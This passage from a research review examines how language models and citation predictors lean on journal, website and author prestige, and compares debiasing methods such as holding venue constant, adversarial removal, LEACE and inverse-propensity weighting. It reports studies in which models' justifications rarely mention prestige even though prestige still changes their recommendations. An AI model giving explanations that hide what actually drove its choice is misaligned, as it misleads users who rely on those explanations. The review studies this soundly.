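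The experiment shows that newer models still react to where an item comes from. In every model and kind of search, the same items did better under the name of a website the model favored than under one it tended to avoid. A website's name doesn't establish a journal's prestige, however, since ScienceDirect hosts both famous and obscure journals.

Models' website preferences could also outweigh how well an item met the requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the websites were reversed, they did so only 2% of the time. These figures cover shopping and hotels as well as papers.

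The study also shows one way a language model can acquire such a shortcut. Song and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When one source supplied the better answer more often, the models learned to prefer that source. Balancing the pairs could reduce an existing preference.

### Telling a model to ignore prestige

Jinadu and colleagues tested two debiasing prompts. In the mild one, they told models to ignore author fame, institutional prestige, h-indices and citation counts. In the strong one, they told models to ignore all signs of prestige, including venues, and to judge only the abstract.

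| Instruction | Justifications that mentioned authority | Recommendations changed by flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong prompt reduced mentions of authority by about three quarters but reduced flips by less than a third. Jinadu and colleagues call this difference a say-do gap, but the study's design probably exaggerates it. Both debiasing prompts told the models to justify their choice by technical merit or research content alone, so a model could leave prestige out of its justification simply by following instructions. Random variation also keeps the flip rate from falling to zero.

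Users cannot rely on a model's justification to detect the influence of prestige. GPT-5.4 mentioned authority in only 8.3% of its justifications, although flipping the authority cues changed 22.4% of its recommendations. Venue had the largest effect in the pilot but accounted for less than 3% of all mentions.

The mild prompt seemed to increase the flip rate in the newest models instead of reducing it. The rate rose from 21.2% to 26.0% for GPT-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26.4% to 28.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The increase was statistically significant for the three models combined (p = 0.02) but not for any one of them. The models may have given venue more weight because the mild prompt does not mention it, but nobody has tested this explanation. The strong prompt reduced the flip rate in all eight models.

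Other attempts to reduce the influence of sources have had mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that telling models to disregard sources was largely ineffective. Song and colleagues had more success when they used a prompt to counter the model's assumptions about a source, and when they supplied information missing from the search results. This suggests that models use the source partly to fill gaps in what they know about an item. The best predictor in the linear example likewise relied less on venue when the text was a more accurate measure.

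### Authors and affiliations

Reviewers normally see a paper before it has a venue, so tests of AI reviewers vary the author or affiliation instead. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented ten recent *PNAS* articles as the work of invented authors. They paired each of 40 names with four universities (Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states). GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered five prompts 50 times for each combination of article, name and university. The prompts asked it to act as an editor and as a specialist reviewer. With anonymous controls, this produced 402,500 responses.

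A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality scores by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

Most of the effects on rejection were not statistically significant after correction. A less prestigious university raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2% (p = 0.045) and hardly affected the editor's. The exception was that women's rejection rate, relative to men's, was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at the prestigious ones.

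These findings come from the August 2026 version of the paper. The first version stated the rejection effect more strongly, and that claim is still cited. For example, *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) cites the paper as showing "significantly higher rejection risks".

The large number of responses makes the averages precise for these ten articles, but ten articles are a small sample of the literature. *PNAS* had also accepted all ten, and Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers.

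Howell and colleagues call the difference in scores bias because the content was identical, so the affiliation carried no information about the work. But a reviewer who cannot assess a paper perfectly might reasonably treat affiliation as weak evidence of quality. A better reason to hide the affiliation from the reviewer is to avoid counting prestige twice, since the editor can usually see the affiliation too and may take it into account.

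Other experiments found larger effects. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) attached different names and affiliations to 330 economics papers and had four models from 2024 and 2025 rate them on a scale of 1 to 6. GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher when they carried the name of a leading male economist, while random names made no significant difference. All four models gave higher ratings to papers attributed to MIT or Harvard than to anonymous versions.

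Low prestige may have a stronger effect than high prestige. In an experiment in *When AI reviews science* (2026), a high-prestige source raised two models' average score by 0.25 points, and a low-prestige source lowered it by 0.72. The pattern held for papers ranging from rejected submissions to those chosen for conference talks.

Sajeva and Merialdo found a similar asymmetry when they gave abstracts with invented CVs to four models from 2023 and 2024. However, they looked for increases among the abstracts with the lowest initial scores and for decreases among those with the highest. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average when anything in the prompt changes, so prestige may not have caused some of the shifts. A neutral CV would have been a useful comparison.

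A model's stated score can also hide an effect. Suppose a model gives a paper a 6 with 80% probability and a 7 with 20%, and changing the affiliation shifts these probabilities to 55% and 45%. The most likely score is still 6, but the average rises from 6.2 to 6.45. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written reviews strongly favored highly ranked institutions, and hidden preferences became more visible when they examined such probabilities.

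### Which generations of models the tests cover

| Study | What the experimenters varied | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Website | GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash and others (2026) |
| Jinadu and colleagues | Venue, authors, affiliations and citations together | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) |
| Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache | A candidate's journal and institution | Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) |
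| Khan and colleagues | Venue | GPT-4.1 Mini (2025) |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Author and affiliation | Gemma 3 27B (2025) |
| Howell and colleagues | Author and affiliation | GPT-4o-mini (2024) |
| Sajeva and Merialdo | CV and famous names | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) |

Only two of these studies include models released in 2026, and neither isolates the effect of journal prestige on those models. None of the studies covers the most capable models available at the end of 2026.

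It is unclear whether reliance on prestige declines as models improve. The newest commercial models had the lowest flip rates in Jinadu and colleagues' study, but a model whose answers vary less from run to run would have a lower flip rate even if it relied on prestige just as much. Song and colleagues found stronger preferences in newer Qwen and Llama models than in older ones. Both Khan and colleagues and Sajeva and Merialdo found that larger models were generally more affected, perhaps because they have learned more about the reputations of venues and authors.

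### Judgement or recognition?

The surest way to stop a model from using a paper's stated venue is to remove the venue from the prompt. This works only if the model cannot infer the venue, or the authors' reputation, from the text.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues removed journal and author names from 1,220 economics papers and collected more than 29,000 evaluations from four models. Of the papers, 1,000 came from 100 ranked journals, 100 came from unranked journals, and AI wrote 120. The models received the full text and rated each paper as if reviewing it for a leading economics journal.

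In nearly all subfields, scores fell steadily as journal rank declined. Papers from journals ranked 26th to 100th generally scored up to about 0.5 points lower than those from the top 25, and papers from unranked journals scored 0.8 to 1.2 points lower. The models may have judged the papers much as editors had, or may have recognised the papers or their likely journals.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues chose papers published after the models' training data ended, but this offers limited protection against a model recognizing them. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini had no internet access but correctly named who wrote 6 of 10 *PNAS* articles published after its training data ended. It had encountered the titles and authors through preprints and press coverage. Howell and colleagues then altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors. Most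 economics papers also circulate before publication, so a model could know who wrote a paper without knowing which journal had accepted it.

When Gemma 3 received only 0.1% or 1% of each paper, about 12 or 120 words on average, its scores hardly varied with journal rank, but they were clearly related to it when Gemma received half the paper or all of it. This is evidence against simple recognition, because a model that recognised papers from a few words should not have needed so much text. But a longer text also contains more clues to the journal, such as its usual methods and house style, so Gemma may still have been inferring the venue.

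Style may also influence scores even when the model doesn't identify the journal. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, studied ChatGPT's scores for 99,277 articles submitted to the UK's Research Excellence Framework. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, released in 2024 and 2025. Earlier studies they cite found that ChatGPT gives higher scores to articles in higher-impact journals but can rarely identify the journal from the title and abstract.

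In a sample of 500 clinical medicine articles, ChatGPT's scores correlated at 0.31 with the number of words per sentence in the abstract, compared with 0.15 for Thelwall's own scores. If prestigious journals publish more complex abstracts, a preference for complex language would also favour those journals. Kousha and Thelwall did not test whether the language caused the higher scores.

Models can also infer authors from a paper's subject. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models were trained, along with five possible authors from the same field. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, ranked the true author first 42% of the time, against 20% by chance. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11%, which is worse than chance and therefore a poor baseline. Choosing from five names is also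 easier than identifying an author without a list. But the result shows that an anonymous abstract can still reveal something about its author, and therefore about the author's reputation.

When all the papers come from one venue, as in Tong and colleagues' test on ICLR submissions, inferring the venue doesn't help a model. The model could still use clues to the authors' identities, so a stricter test would also compare papers by equally well-known authors.

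## Is it enough to delete the venue field?

If a modeller deletes the venue field, the model can still infer venue from other inputs, and training gives those inputs some of the weight that venue would have had. Two other methods use the venue field during training. One assigns every paper the same venue when predicting. The other erases venue from the model's internal representation of the text, but this also removes information about merit.

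### A predictor without journals or authors

Balzer and Benlahlou (2024), in *Mitigating Consequences of Prestige in Citations of Publications*, predicted the citations of biomedical papers without using journal or author fields. They merged two open databases and kept 14,471,025 papers from 1998 to 2018. Their main outcome, available for 12.8 million of these papers, is a citation count that gives more weight to citations from high-ranking journals. They put it on a roughly logarithmic scale, fitted linear regressions to 80% of each year's papers and tested them on the rest.

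| Inputs | Variation explained (training papers) | Average error (test papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight numbers, including title length, page count, number of references and their average age | 30.3% | 1.122 |
| The same, plus year, language, subfield, open access, and whether the paper is clinical or a research article | 41.5% | 1.017 |
| The same, plus publication type | 42.7% | 1.005 |

For well-cited papers, an error of 1.005 means the prediction is off by a factor of about 2.7. The number of references was one of the strongest predictors. In the smallest model, 1% more references was associated with about 0.7% more weighted citations. Part of the improvement in the second row probably comes from the year, because older papers have had more time to collect citations.

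Balzer and Benlahlou conclude that their predictions are about as good as those in earlier studies and could give funders a more objective measure than citations. However, they did not test a model that included journals and authors on the same papers, so their results don't show how much leaving these out reduces accuracy. They acknowledge that leaving them out also removes information unrelated to prestige, and that the results may not hold outside biomedicine.

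Deleting the venue field also leaves prestige in the outcome, because the model still learns to predict any citations a paper received because of its journal. Weighting each citation by the citing journal's rank adds prestige to the outcome a second time.

Some of the remaining inputs may also depend on the journal. Journals limit the length of papers and reference lists, and many decide whether an article is open access. Page counts and open-access status come from the published version, and PubMed adds its subject terms after publication, so a reviewer would not have these inputs at submission, although Balzer and Benlahlou describe them as available then. The inputs can also be manipulated, contrary to what Balzer and Benlahlou suggest, since authors could raise their predicted citations by adding references.

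### Traces of the journal in the text

Thelwall (2022), in *Can the quality of published academic journal articles be assessed*, found that an article's text can act as a proxy for its journal, meaning that the text carries information about the journal. Thelwall sorted journals into thirds by citation rate and trained models to predict each article's third, as a stand-in for the article's quality. The models beat the baseline in all 326 fields, partly by using journals' writing styles and topics. This substantially shifted the average scores of countries and institutions.

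The outcome was a property of the journal, so identifying the journal was enough to predict it. The study therefore shows that text contains some information about the journal, but not how much a model trained on experts' scores would rely on that information.

In their later study of the UK's REF scores, Thelwall and colleagues removed copyright notices, standard headings and other boilerplate from the abstracts, but house style remained. In *Terms in journal articles associating with high quality*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) searched 122,331 REF articles, after similar cleaning, for words and phrases that were more common at some quality levels than at others. In the life sciences and medicine, one of these was "here we show that", which is common in several prestigious journals. The word "we" appeared in 60.8% of the extracts from all the articles, but in 99% of abstracts in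 *Nature*, 96% in *Science* and 94% in *The Lancet*.

An abstract without "we" is about 39 times as common among REF articles in general as in *Nature*. Finding the word is a much weaker clue to the venue, but a model can combine it with many others. Statements about funding were also associated with higher scores, mainly because *The Lancet* and its sister journals put them in the abstract.

Macri, Bacchi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ability of Open-Source Artificial Intelligence to Predict Accepting-Journal Impact Factor*, tested how well models can predict a journal's prestige without its name. They used 10,813 articles on ophthalmology, radiology and neurology from 382 journals. BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted whether a journal was in the bottom, middle or top third by impact factor with 75.0% accuracy, and logistic regression reached 65.4%. The inputs included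 author names and subject terms as well as the title and abstract, so the text alone might reveal less. The share of articles in each third is unclear, so it is hard to say how accurate a constant guess would be.

Systems that recommend journals to authors are further evidence that a paper's text can reveal its venue. Macri and colleagues cite a 2022 system that suggests three venues for a computer-science paper from its abstract and keywords, and the correct venue was among them 92% of the time. Kousha and Thelwall note that ChatGPT can rarely do this. Training on papers with known venues evidently makes the task much easier. A citation model also only has to estimate the journal's prestige roughly, not identify the journal.

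Deleting the proxies as well would leave a model with very little. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* argues that excluding every correlate of race from an algorithm is unlikely to work because nearly all inputs correlate with race. Most useful facts about a paper likewise correlate somewhat with its venue. Checking the inputs one at a time could also miss a proxy. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson define a proxy as a component of a model that correlates closely with the protected variable and influences the model's output. A component can combine several inputs that individually reveal little about the journal, such as page count, the word "we" and a funding statement.

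### Why deletion inflates other weights

Suppose a paper's citation score y is the sum of what its text contributes, t, and what its venue contributes, v. Papers with better texts tend to get into better venues:

y = t + v
v = 0.5t + noise

A regression on both inputs gives t a weight of 1. If the modeller deletes v, the text also has to account for the part of v that goes with it:

y = t + 0.5t + noise = 1.5t + noise

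Deleting the venue field raises the weight on text quality, t, from 1 to 1.5, and the added 0.5 is the effect of venue. The new weight is right for forecasting the citations of a paper whose venue is unknown, as long as better texts keep getting into better venues. But it is too high for comparing papers as if they had all appeared in the same venue, because a paper whose text is 2 points better would score 3 points higher instead of 2.

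Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, address the same problem in models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service. Such models often may not use race, gender or age, but postcodes and credit scores correlate with them. Pope and Sydnor's solution is to fit the model with the sensitive field included and then set that field to a common value, such as its average, for everyone when predicting. In the example, the prediction becomes

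t + average v

The weight on t is 1 again, and venue can't affect the ranking.

To compare the methods' errors, suppose t has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, so v has variance 0.5. In the last column of the table, v has the same variance but does not depend on t.

| Method | Weight on t | Squared error while venue depends on text | Squared error once it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep venue | 1 | 0 | 0 |
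| Delete venue | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Hold venue constant | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delete venue and everything that correlates with it | – | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Keeping venue gives the most accurate forecasts in both columns, because venue does add citations in this example. At first, holding venue constant is less accurate than deleting it, but the error doesn't grow when the link between text and venue breaks. Holding it constant is also far more accurate than deleting both venue and its correlates. Pope and Sydnor likewise claim that their method removes proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than banning the contentious variables outright.

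### When holding venue constant fails

Holding venue constant assumes that the weight on venue measures only the effect of venue. If venue is also evidence of merit, this method discards that evidence and leaves too little weight on the text. In the earlier linear example, where venue and text were both noisy measures of merit, the weight on text is still only 0.143 when venue is held constant. The error is 0.776, compared with 0.667 for the text-only model. Deleting venue is therefore better in that example, but holding it constant is better for comparing papers' citations as if they had all appeared in the same venue.

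It can also matter which constant the modeller chooses. Suppose a paper's citations depend on its novelty, its clarity and an interaction between novelty and venue:

y = novelty + clarity + venue × novelty

Paper A has a novelty of 3 and a clarity of 0, and paper B has a novelty of 0 and a clarity of 4. B scores higher, by 4 to 3, if the modeller sets venue to 0, but A scores higher, by 6 to 4, if the modeller sets it to 1, so the ranking depends on the chosen venue. If a famous journal helps junior authors more, as Traag suggests, that would be an interaction of this kind.

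Text that encodes venue causes a different problem. Suppose a style feature s is always equal to v. The data cannot distinguish a model that uses t + v from one that uses t + s or any mixture of the two. Training that favours small weights will choose

t + 0.5v + 0.5s

Setting v to a constant now removes only half of the venue effect, because the other half remains in s. Real text reveals the venue less exactly, but the venue field is also inexact. If the field records only a journal's tier, the model can use house style to distinguish journals within a tier, and that part of the venue effect stays in the text weights.

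### A parallel in search ranking

People click on the top search results partly because they are at the top, so websites that rank results face a similar problem. *Linear-PAL* (Pawar, 2026) uses clicks from Viator, a website that sells tours and activities. The data contain 4.2 million records, each pairing a user with an item. Pawar trained models on the first 35 days of data and tested them on the next 10.

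Linear-PAL is a logistic regression with three parts:

log-odds of a click = position effect + item effect + interaction of item and position

When ranking, the model scores every item as if it were in first position. The position effect is then the same for every item and cannot change the order. The interaction remains, so the score estimates how well each item would do at the top of the page.

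Pawar compared this model with a neural network and with a combination of a neural network and decision trees. Here the AUC measures how well each model ranks clicked items above unclicked ones.

| Model | AUC for predicting clicks | AUC for relevance, with position held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.8066 | – |
| Neural network | 0.8181 | 0.6685 |
| Neural network and trees | 0.8187 | 0.6736 |
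| Linear-PAL | 0.8159 | 0.7626 |

The two deep models predicted clicks best, but only by about 0.012 over position alone. When position was held constant, they did much worse than the linear model. Pawar concludes that they had overfitted to position and learned too little about the items. A citation model that has suffered gradient starvation would have the same weakness, because holding the venue constant would not improve the poor text weights it learned while the venue was available.

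Linear-PAL also needed a very strong penalty on large weights. A weaker penalty gave the best click predictions but lower relevance scores, so a developer who tuned the model on clicks would have chosen the wrong setting. Linear-PAL spreads information about position over thousands of rare combinations of item and position, and a penalty shrinks the weights on rare combinations most. With venue as a single number from 1 to 5, a penalty could instead increase the model's reliance on venue, since Bombari and Mondelli found that a penalty can increase reliance on a spurious feature.

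There are two reasons to be cautious about the relevance scores. First, the paper's discussion gives Linear-PAL's score as 0.7346 instead of 0.7626, though the lower figure is still well above the deep models' scores. Second, the test clicks came from pages on which position had influenced people's choices. A strong penalty could make the model attribute some of position's effect to features such as an item's past click rate, just as deleting v raised the weight on t, and this would raise its score on those clicks. A website can check for this by showing some users the results in random order, but the equivalent check for venue would require assigning papers to journals at random, which no one can do.

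### Adversarial removal

Adversarial removal targets the proxies in the text itself. A text model has an encoder, which turns the paper into a list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor, which uses those numbers to estimate citations. The modeller adds a second network, the discriminator, and trains it to guess the venue from the representation. The encoder and predictor are trained together to minimise

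prediction error − λ × discriminator's error

The minus sign means the encoder does better when the discriminator does worse. A larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding venue and less on predicting citations. In practice, software reverses the sign of the discriminator's gradient before passing it back to the encoder, so the encoder's updates make venue harder to guess instead of easier. Lu and colleagues' BA-Cite includes an adversarial term of this kind.

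A representation may still contain venue information even if the discriminator ends up no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) demonstrated this problem with demographic attributes in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while hiding the author's race, gender or age. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training, they froze each encoder and trained a new classifier to recover the hidden attribute from the representation.

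| Main task | Hidden attribute | Fresh classifier's accuracy without adversarial training | Fresh classifier's accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The original discriminators were right about 50% of the time, but the fresh classifiers did better in every case. For sentiment and race, the fresh classifier had the same design as the discriminator and used the same data. On tweets that neither network had seen, its accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Larger discriminators, a larger λ and several discriminators at once helped somewhat, but none removed the information completely.

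The encoder is trained only against the current discriminator, and both keep changing during training. A new classifier can be trained on the fixed representation for as long as necessary, so it may recover venue information that the discriminator did not detect. Anyone who removes venue in this way should therefore test the result with several kinds of new classifier.

If a classifier can recover the venue from a model's representation, the information is still present, but this doesn't show that the predictor uses it. In Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data, race did not help predict sentiment, yet a classifier could still recover it from the representation. A citation predictor is more likely to use venue, because venue does help predict citations.

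### Linear erasure

Later methods replace this contest with a more predictable procedure. R-LACE, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes, still sets a classifier against an eraser but restricts both to linear operations. *LEACE* (2023) goes further and gives an exact formula. It proves that the following conditions are equivalent:

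- No linear classifier can predict venue from the representation better than a constant guess.
- The average representation is the same for every venue.
- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with venue.

Many transformations meet these conditions, including one that replaces every paper's representation with zeros. LEACE chooses the one that changes the representation least. For a venue field with two values, such as top and other, it first finds the best linear guess of venue from the whole representation, centred so that its average is zero. It then corrects each number x in the representation:

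erased x = x − (covariance of x with venue / variance of the guess) × guess

The modeller needs venue labels to derive this formula but not to apply it, so it also works for new papers whose venue is unknown.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose papers in top venues have very short or very long titles, other papers have medium-length titles, and both groups have the same average title length. A linear classifier cannot use title length to recognise the top venues, but a neural network can. The guarantee also holds exactly only for the papers the modeller used to derive the formula. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that small differences between the group averages can reappear in new data. The squared difference is roughly proportional to the length of the representation divided by the number of papers used, so using ten times as many papers would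 reduce it to about a tenth.

### Why perfect erasure discards merit

If better papers tend to appear in better venues, removing everything that correlates with venue removes part of merit too. Suppose a representation contains just two numbers, a perfect measure of merit and a measure of house style, both with a variance of 1. Venue has a correlation of 0.6 with merit and 0.8 with style, and merit and style are related only through venue. After LEACE, all that remains is a multiple of

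4 × merit − 3 × style

The erased version has no correlation with venue, because 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. But it gives a paper a lower score for reading like an article in a prestigious journal, whatever the paper's merit. The original representation encoded merit exactly, but the erased version has a correlation of only 0.70 with merit.

Even a better eraser could not avoid the loss altogether. If merit and venue correlate at r, a score uncorrelated with venue can correlate with merit at no more than √(1 − r²). With r = 0.6, the limit is 0.8.

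He and colleagues proved a related result for outcomes and attributes with two values each. Suppose that 80% of papers in top venues are good, compared with 30% of papers elsewhere. A score of 1 for good papers and 0 for weak ones would average 0.8 in top venues and 0.3 elsewhere. Linear erasure forbids this, because the averages have to be equal. If good papers must still score one point more than weak ones in both groups, the scores have to look like this, apart from a constant:

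| | Good paper | Weak paper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top venue | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Other venue | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

Erasure has reversed the bias towards prestige, so papers in top venues now score half a point less than equally good papers elsewhere.

He and colleagues also derived a formula for how erasure affects rankings, assuming that scores in each of the four groups follow bell curves with the same spread. If that spread is half a point, a good paper from a top venue outranks a weak paper from elsewhere 92% of the time before erasure and 76% of the time after. If half of all papers are in top venues, the AUC over all pairs of good and weak papers falls from 0.92 to 0.83. They found that predicted and measured losses were correlated across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces.

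SPLINCE, another linear eraser, also preserves the representation's covariance with the outcome. But a linear predictor retrained without a penalty makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE, so this does not resolve the conflict.

The proposed method, TC-LEACE, removes only the venue information that remains among papers with the same outcome. It does this by applying the LEACE formula to the differences between venues within each outcome group. In the example with merit and style, it would leave merit untouched and keep only the part of style that merit predicts. The remaining score would still correlate with venue, but only because merit correlates with venue.

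He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. They wanted to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat it. About 88% of the scans with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear predictors lost with LEACE, and among patients with the same diagnosis, it hid the tube about as well as LEACE did.

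The experiment also shows how a standard check can mislead. The diagnosis alone is enough to guess whether a patient has a tube with an AUC of about 0.89. After LEACE, a classifier that saw only the representation did worse than this, but the representation still revealed something beyond the diagnosis, because a classifier could detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. For papers, the equivalent test is whether a classifier can guess the venue among papers of equal merit.

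Both that test and TC-LEACE require a measure of merit, and citations are a poor substitute. In the example where y = t + v, if two papers have the same citation score, the one with more help from its venue must have the weaker text. Removing venue differences among equally cited papers would therefore also remove some of the text's real contribution. Ratings from experts who couldn't see the journal would be a better measure. Alternatively, a modeller could weight the training papers to make merit and venue independent. Then removing venue would no longer require removing merit.

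## Does inverse-propensity weighting remove the shortcut?

Inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) can remove the correlation that leads a model to rely on venue, but only if venue does not affect the outcome and the training data contain enough papers that break the usual link between the two. Expert ratings of merit can meet the first condition if the experts do not know which journal published the paper, but citations cannot. Large networks can fit their training papers so closely that the IPW weights stop mattering.

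Researchers use inverse-propensity weights to make venue independent of the outcome in the training data, to correct for citations that are missing because nobody saw the paper, or to estimate the effect of an attribute such as an author's country. The formulas look alike, but the propensity is a different probability in each case.

### Making venue independent of the outcome

Suppose a classifier has to identify highly cited papers, and half of its 1,000 training papers come from top venues. A paper with outcome y and venue v gets the weight

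u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v)

The denominator is the share of papers with that combination of outcome and venue. The numerator is what that share would be if outcome and venue were independent.

| Group | Papers | Share | Share if independent | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top venue, highly cited | 400 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Top venue, little cited | 100 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 250 |
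| Other venue, highly cited | 100 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Other venue, little cited | 400 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 250 |

Before weighting, 80% of papers in top venues are highly cited, compared with 20% elsewhere. After weighting, both figures are 50%, so venue alone no longer predicts whether a paper is highly cited. The propensity here is the probability of a paper's venue given its outcome. Among highly cited papers, the propensity for a top venue is 0.8. Dividing the share of all papers that are in top venues, 0.5, by 0.8 gives the weight of 0.625.

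Weighting has an advantage over deleting the venue field, because after deletion a model can still gain accuracy by inferring the venue from house style. In the weighted data, knowing the venue doesn't improve predictions, so a feature that only reveals the venue doesn't either.

In the earlier linear example, where venue and text were both noisy measures of merit, weighting would reduce the coefficient on venue to 0 and raise the one on text to 0.333. This gives the text-only model, whose error is 0.667 whether or not journals change how they select papers. The modeller gives up the lower error of 0.286 that was available while venue tracked merit.

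### Overlap, variance and clipping

Unequal weights make the results less precise. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted papers that would give the same precision:

(Σ uᵢ)² / Σ uᵢ²

For the table, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640. If the four groups instead contained 490, 10, 10 and 490 papers, the weights would be 0.51 and 25, and the effective sample size would fall to about 78. The 20 exceptions would carry half of the total weight, and a database error in one of them would do as much damage as errors in 49 ordinary papers.

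The method needs overlap, meaning that every combination of venue and outcome must occur in the data. If a combination has no papers, the formula divides by zero, and weighting cannot make up for the missing papers. A modeller who used individual journals instead of two tiers would find many empty combinations.

Continuous scores have a similar problem. If venue and merit both follow bell curves, the variance of the weights becomes infinite once the correlation between venue and merit reaches 0.5. That correlation was 0.82 in the linear example, so a few excellent papers in obscure journals and poor papers in famous journals would dominate the training.

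Modellers often respond by capping the weights, which is called clipping. With a cap of 5 in the 490/10 example, the effective sample size rises from 78 to 477. But 83% of the weighted papers in top venues are then highly cited, compared with 17% elsewhere. This gap is smaller than the original 98% to 2%, but venue is still a strong predictor. A lower cap makes the estimates more stable but leaves more of the shortcut in place.

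### Adding a penalty for differences between venues

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, combined these weights with a penalty that makes a model's representations alike across groups. The method needs a label for the shortcut during training but not when the model makes predictions. It assumes this causal graph:

outcome → relevant features → input ← shortcut

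The outcome and the shortcut may correlate through an unobserved common cause, but neither affects the other. In a photograph of a bird, for example, the species determines the bird's shape and the place determines the background.

Makar and colleagues start from an imaginary unconfounded population, in which outcome and shortcut are each as common as in the training data but independent of each other. They prove that the best predictor in this population uses only the relevant features, and that its error stays the same however the link between outcome and shortcut changes. The weights u(y, v) make the training data imitate this population. With unlimited data they would be enough, but with limited data large weights make the model unstable. Makar and colleagues therefore minimise

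Σ uᵢ · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + α · MMD²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much the representations differ between two groups, here papers from top venues and all others. It takes a large family of functions, applies each one to the representations, and finds the largest difference between the groups' averages. For the family that Makar and colleagues use, the MMD is zero only if the representations have exactly the same distribution in both groups. The penalty can therefore detect differences that linear erasure misses, such as a difference in spread, and it does so without the second network that adversarial removal requires.

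The averages in the MMD must use the weights too. In the unweighted table, a classifier that identified every highly cited paper correctly would select 80% of the papers in top venues and 20% of the others. A strict penalty rules out this classifier by requiring the same share in both groups. A classifier that selects half of each group wrongly rejects 30% of the papers in top venues and wrongly selects 30% of the others. Its accuracy is 70%, and no other share does better. In the weighted data, the perfect classifier selects 50% of each group, so the penalty is zero.

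Makar and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as a possible shortcut for detecting pneumonia. They removed many scans of healthy women from the training data, so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The formula then gives each remaining healthy woman a weight of 7. They tested the models on similar data and on data in which half of each sex had pneumonia. The AUC, averaged over five runs, was:

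| Training method | Sex linked to pneumonia | Sex not linked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| MMD penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The full method did best after the link between sex and pneumonia broke, but its score still fell by 0.10. The comparison with ordinary training may make the other methods look better than they are. A model that can use sex as a predictor should do well while sex predicts pneumonia, yet the model with ordinary training scored only 0.71 under that condition, with a large standard error of 0.063.

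In a second experiment, bird species matched the background in 90% of the training images. The full method again did best, especially on test images where this link had changed most. Most of the improvement came from weighting the penalty.

The method also requires the modeller to know the shortcut in advance, and its penalty compares only two groups at a time, so five venue tiers would require ten comparisons. The penalty can overfit, meaning that it is smaller on training data than on new data. Makar and colleagues therefore reject any settings for which the MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, and choose the most accurate model from the rest.

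### When venue affects the outcome

A journal can bring a paper citations, so a citation model violates the assumption that neither variable affects the other. The earlier example, in which a paper's citation score y is the sum of what its text contributes (t) and what its venue contributes (v), shows what goes wrong:

y = t + v

Weighting makes the outcome y independent of the venue effect v. Because the text effect t equals y − v, papers with a larger venue effect have weaker texts on average in the weighted data. A model given both text and venue still learns y = t + v, because the equation holds for every paper whatever its weight, so it relies on venue as much as before.

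If the text is the model's only input, weighting overcorrects. The coefficient on t falls from the 1.5 found earlier to 2.5/3 = 0.83, but it should be 1.

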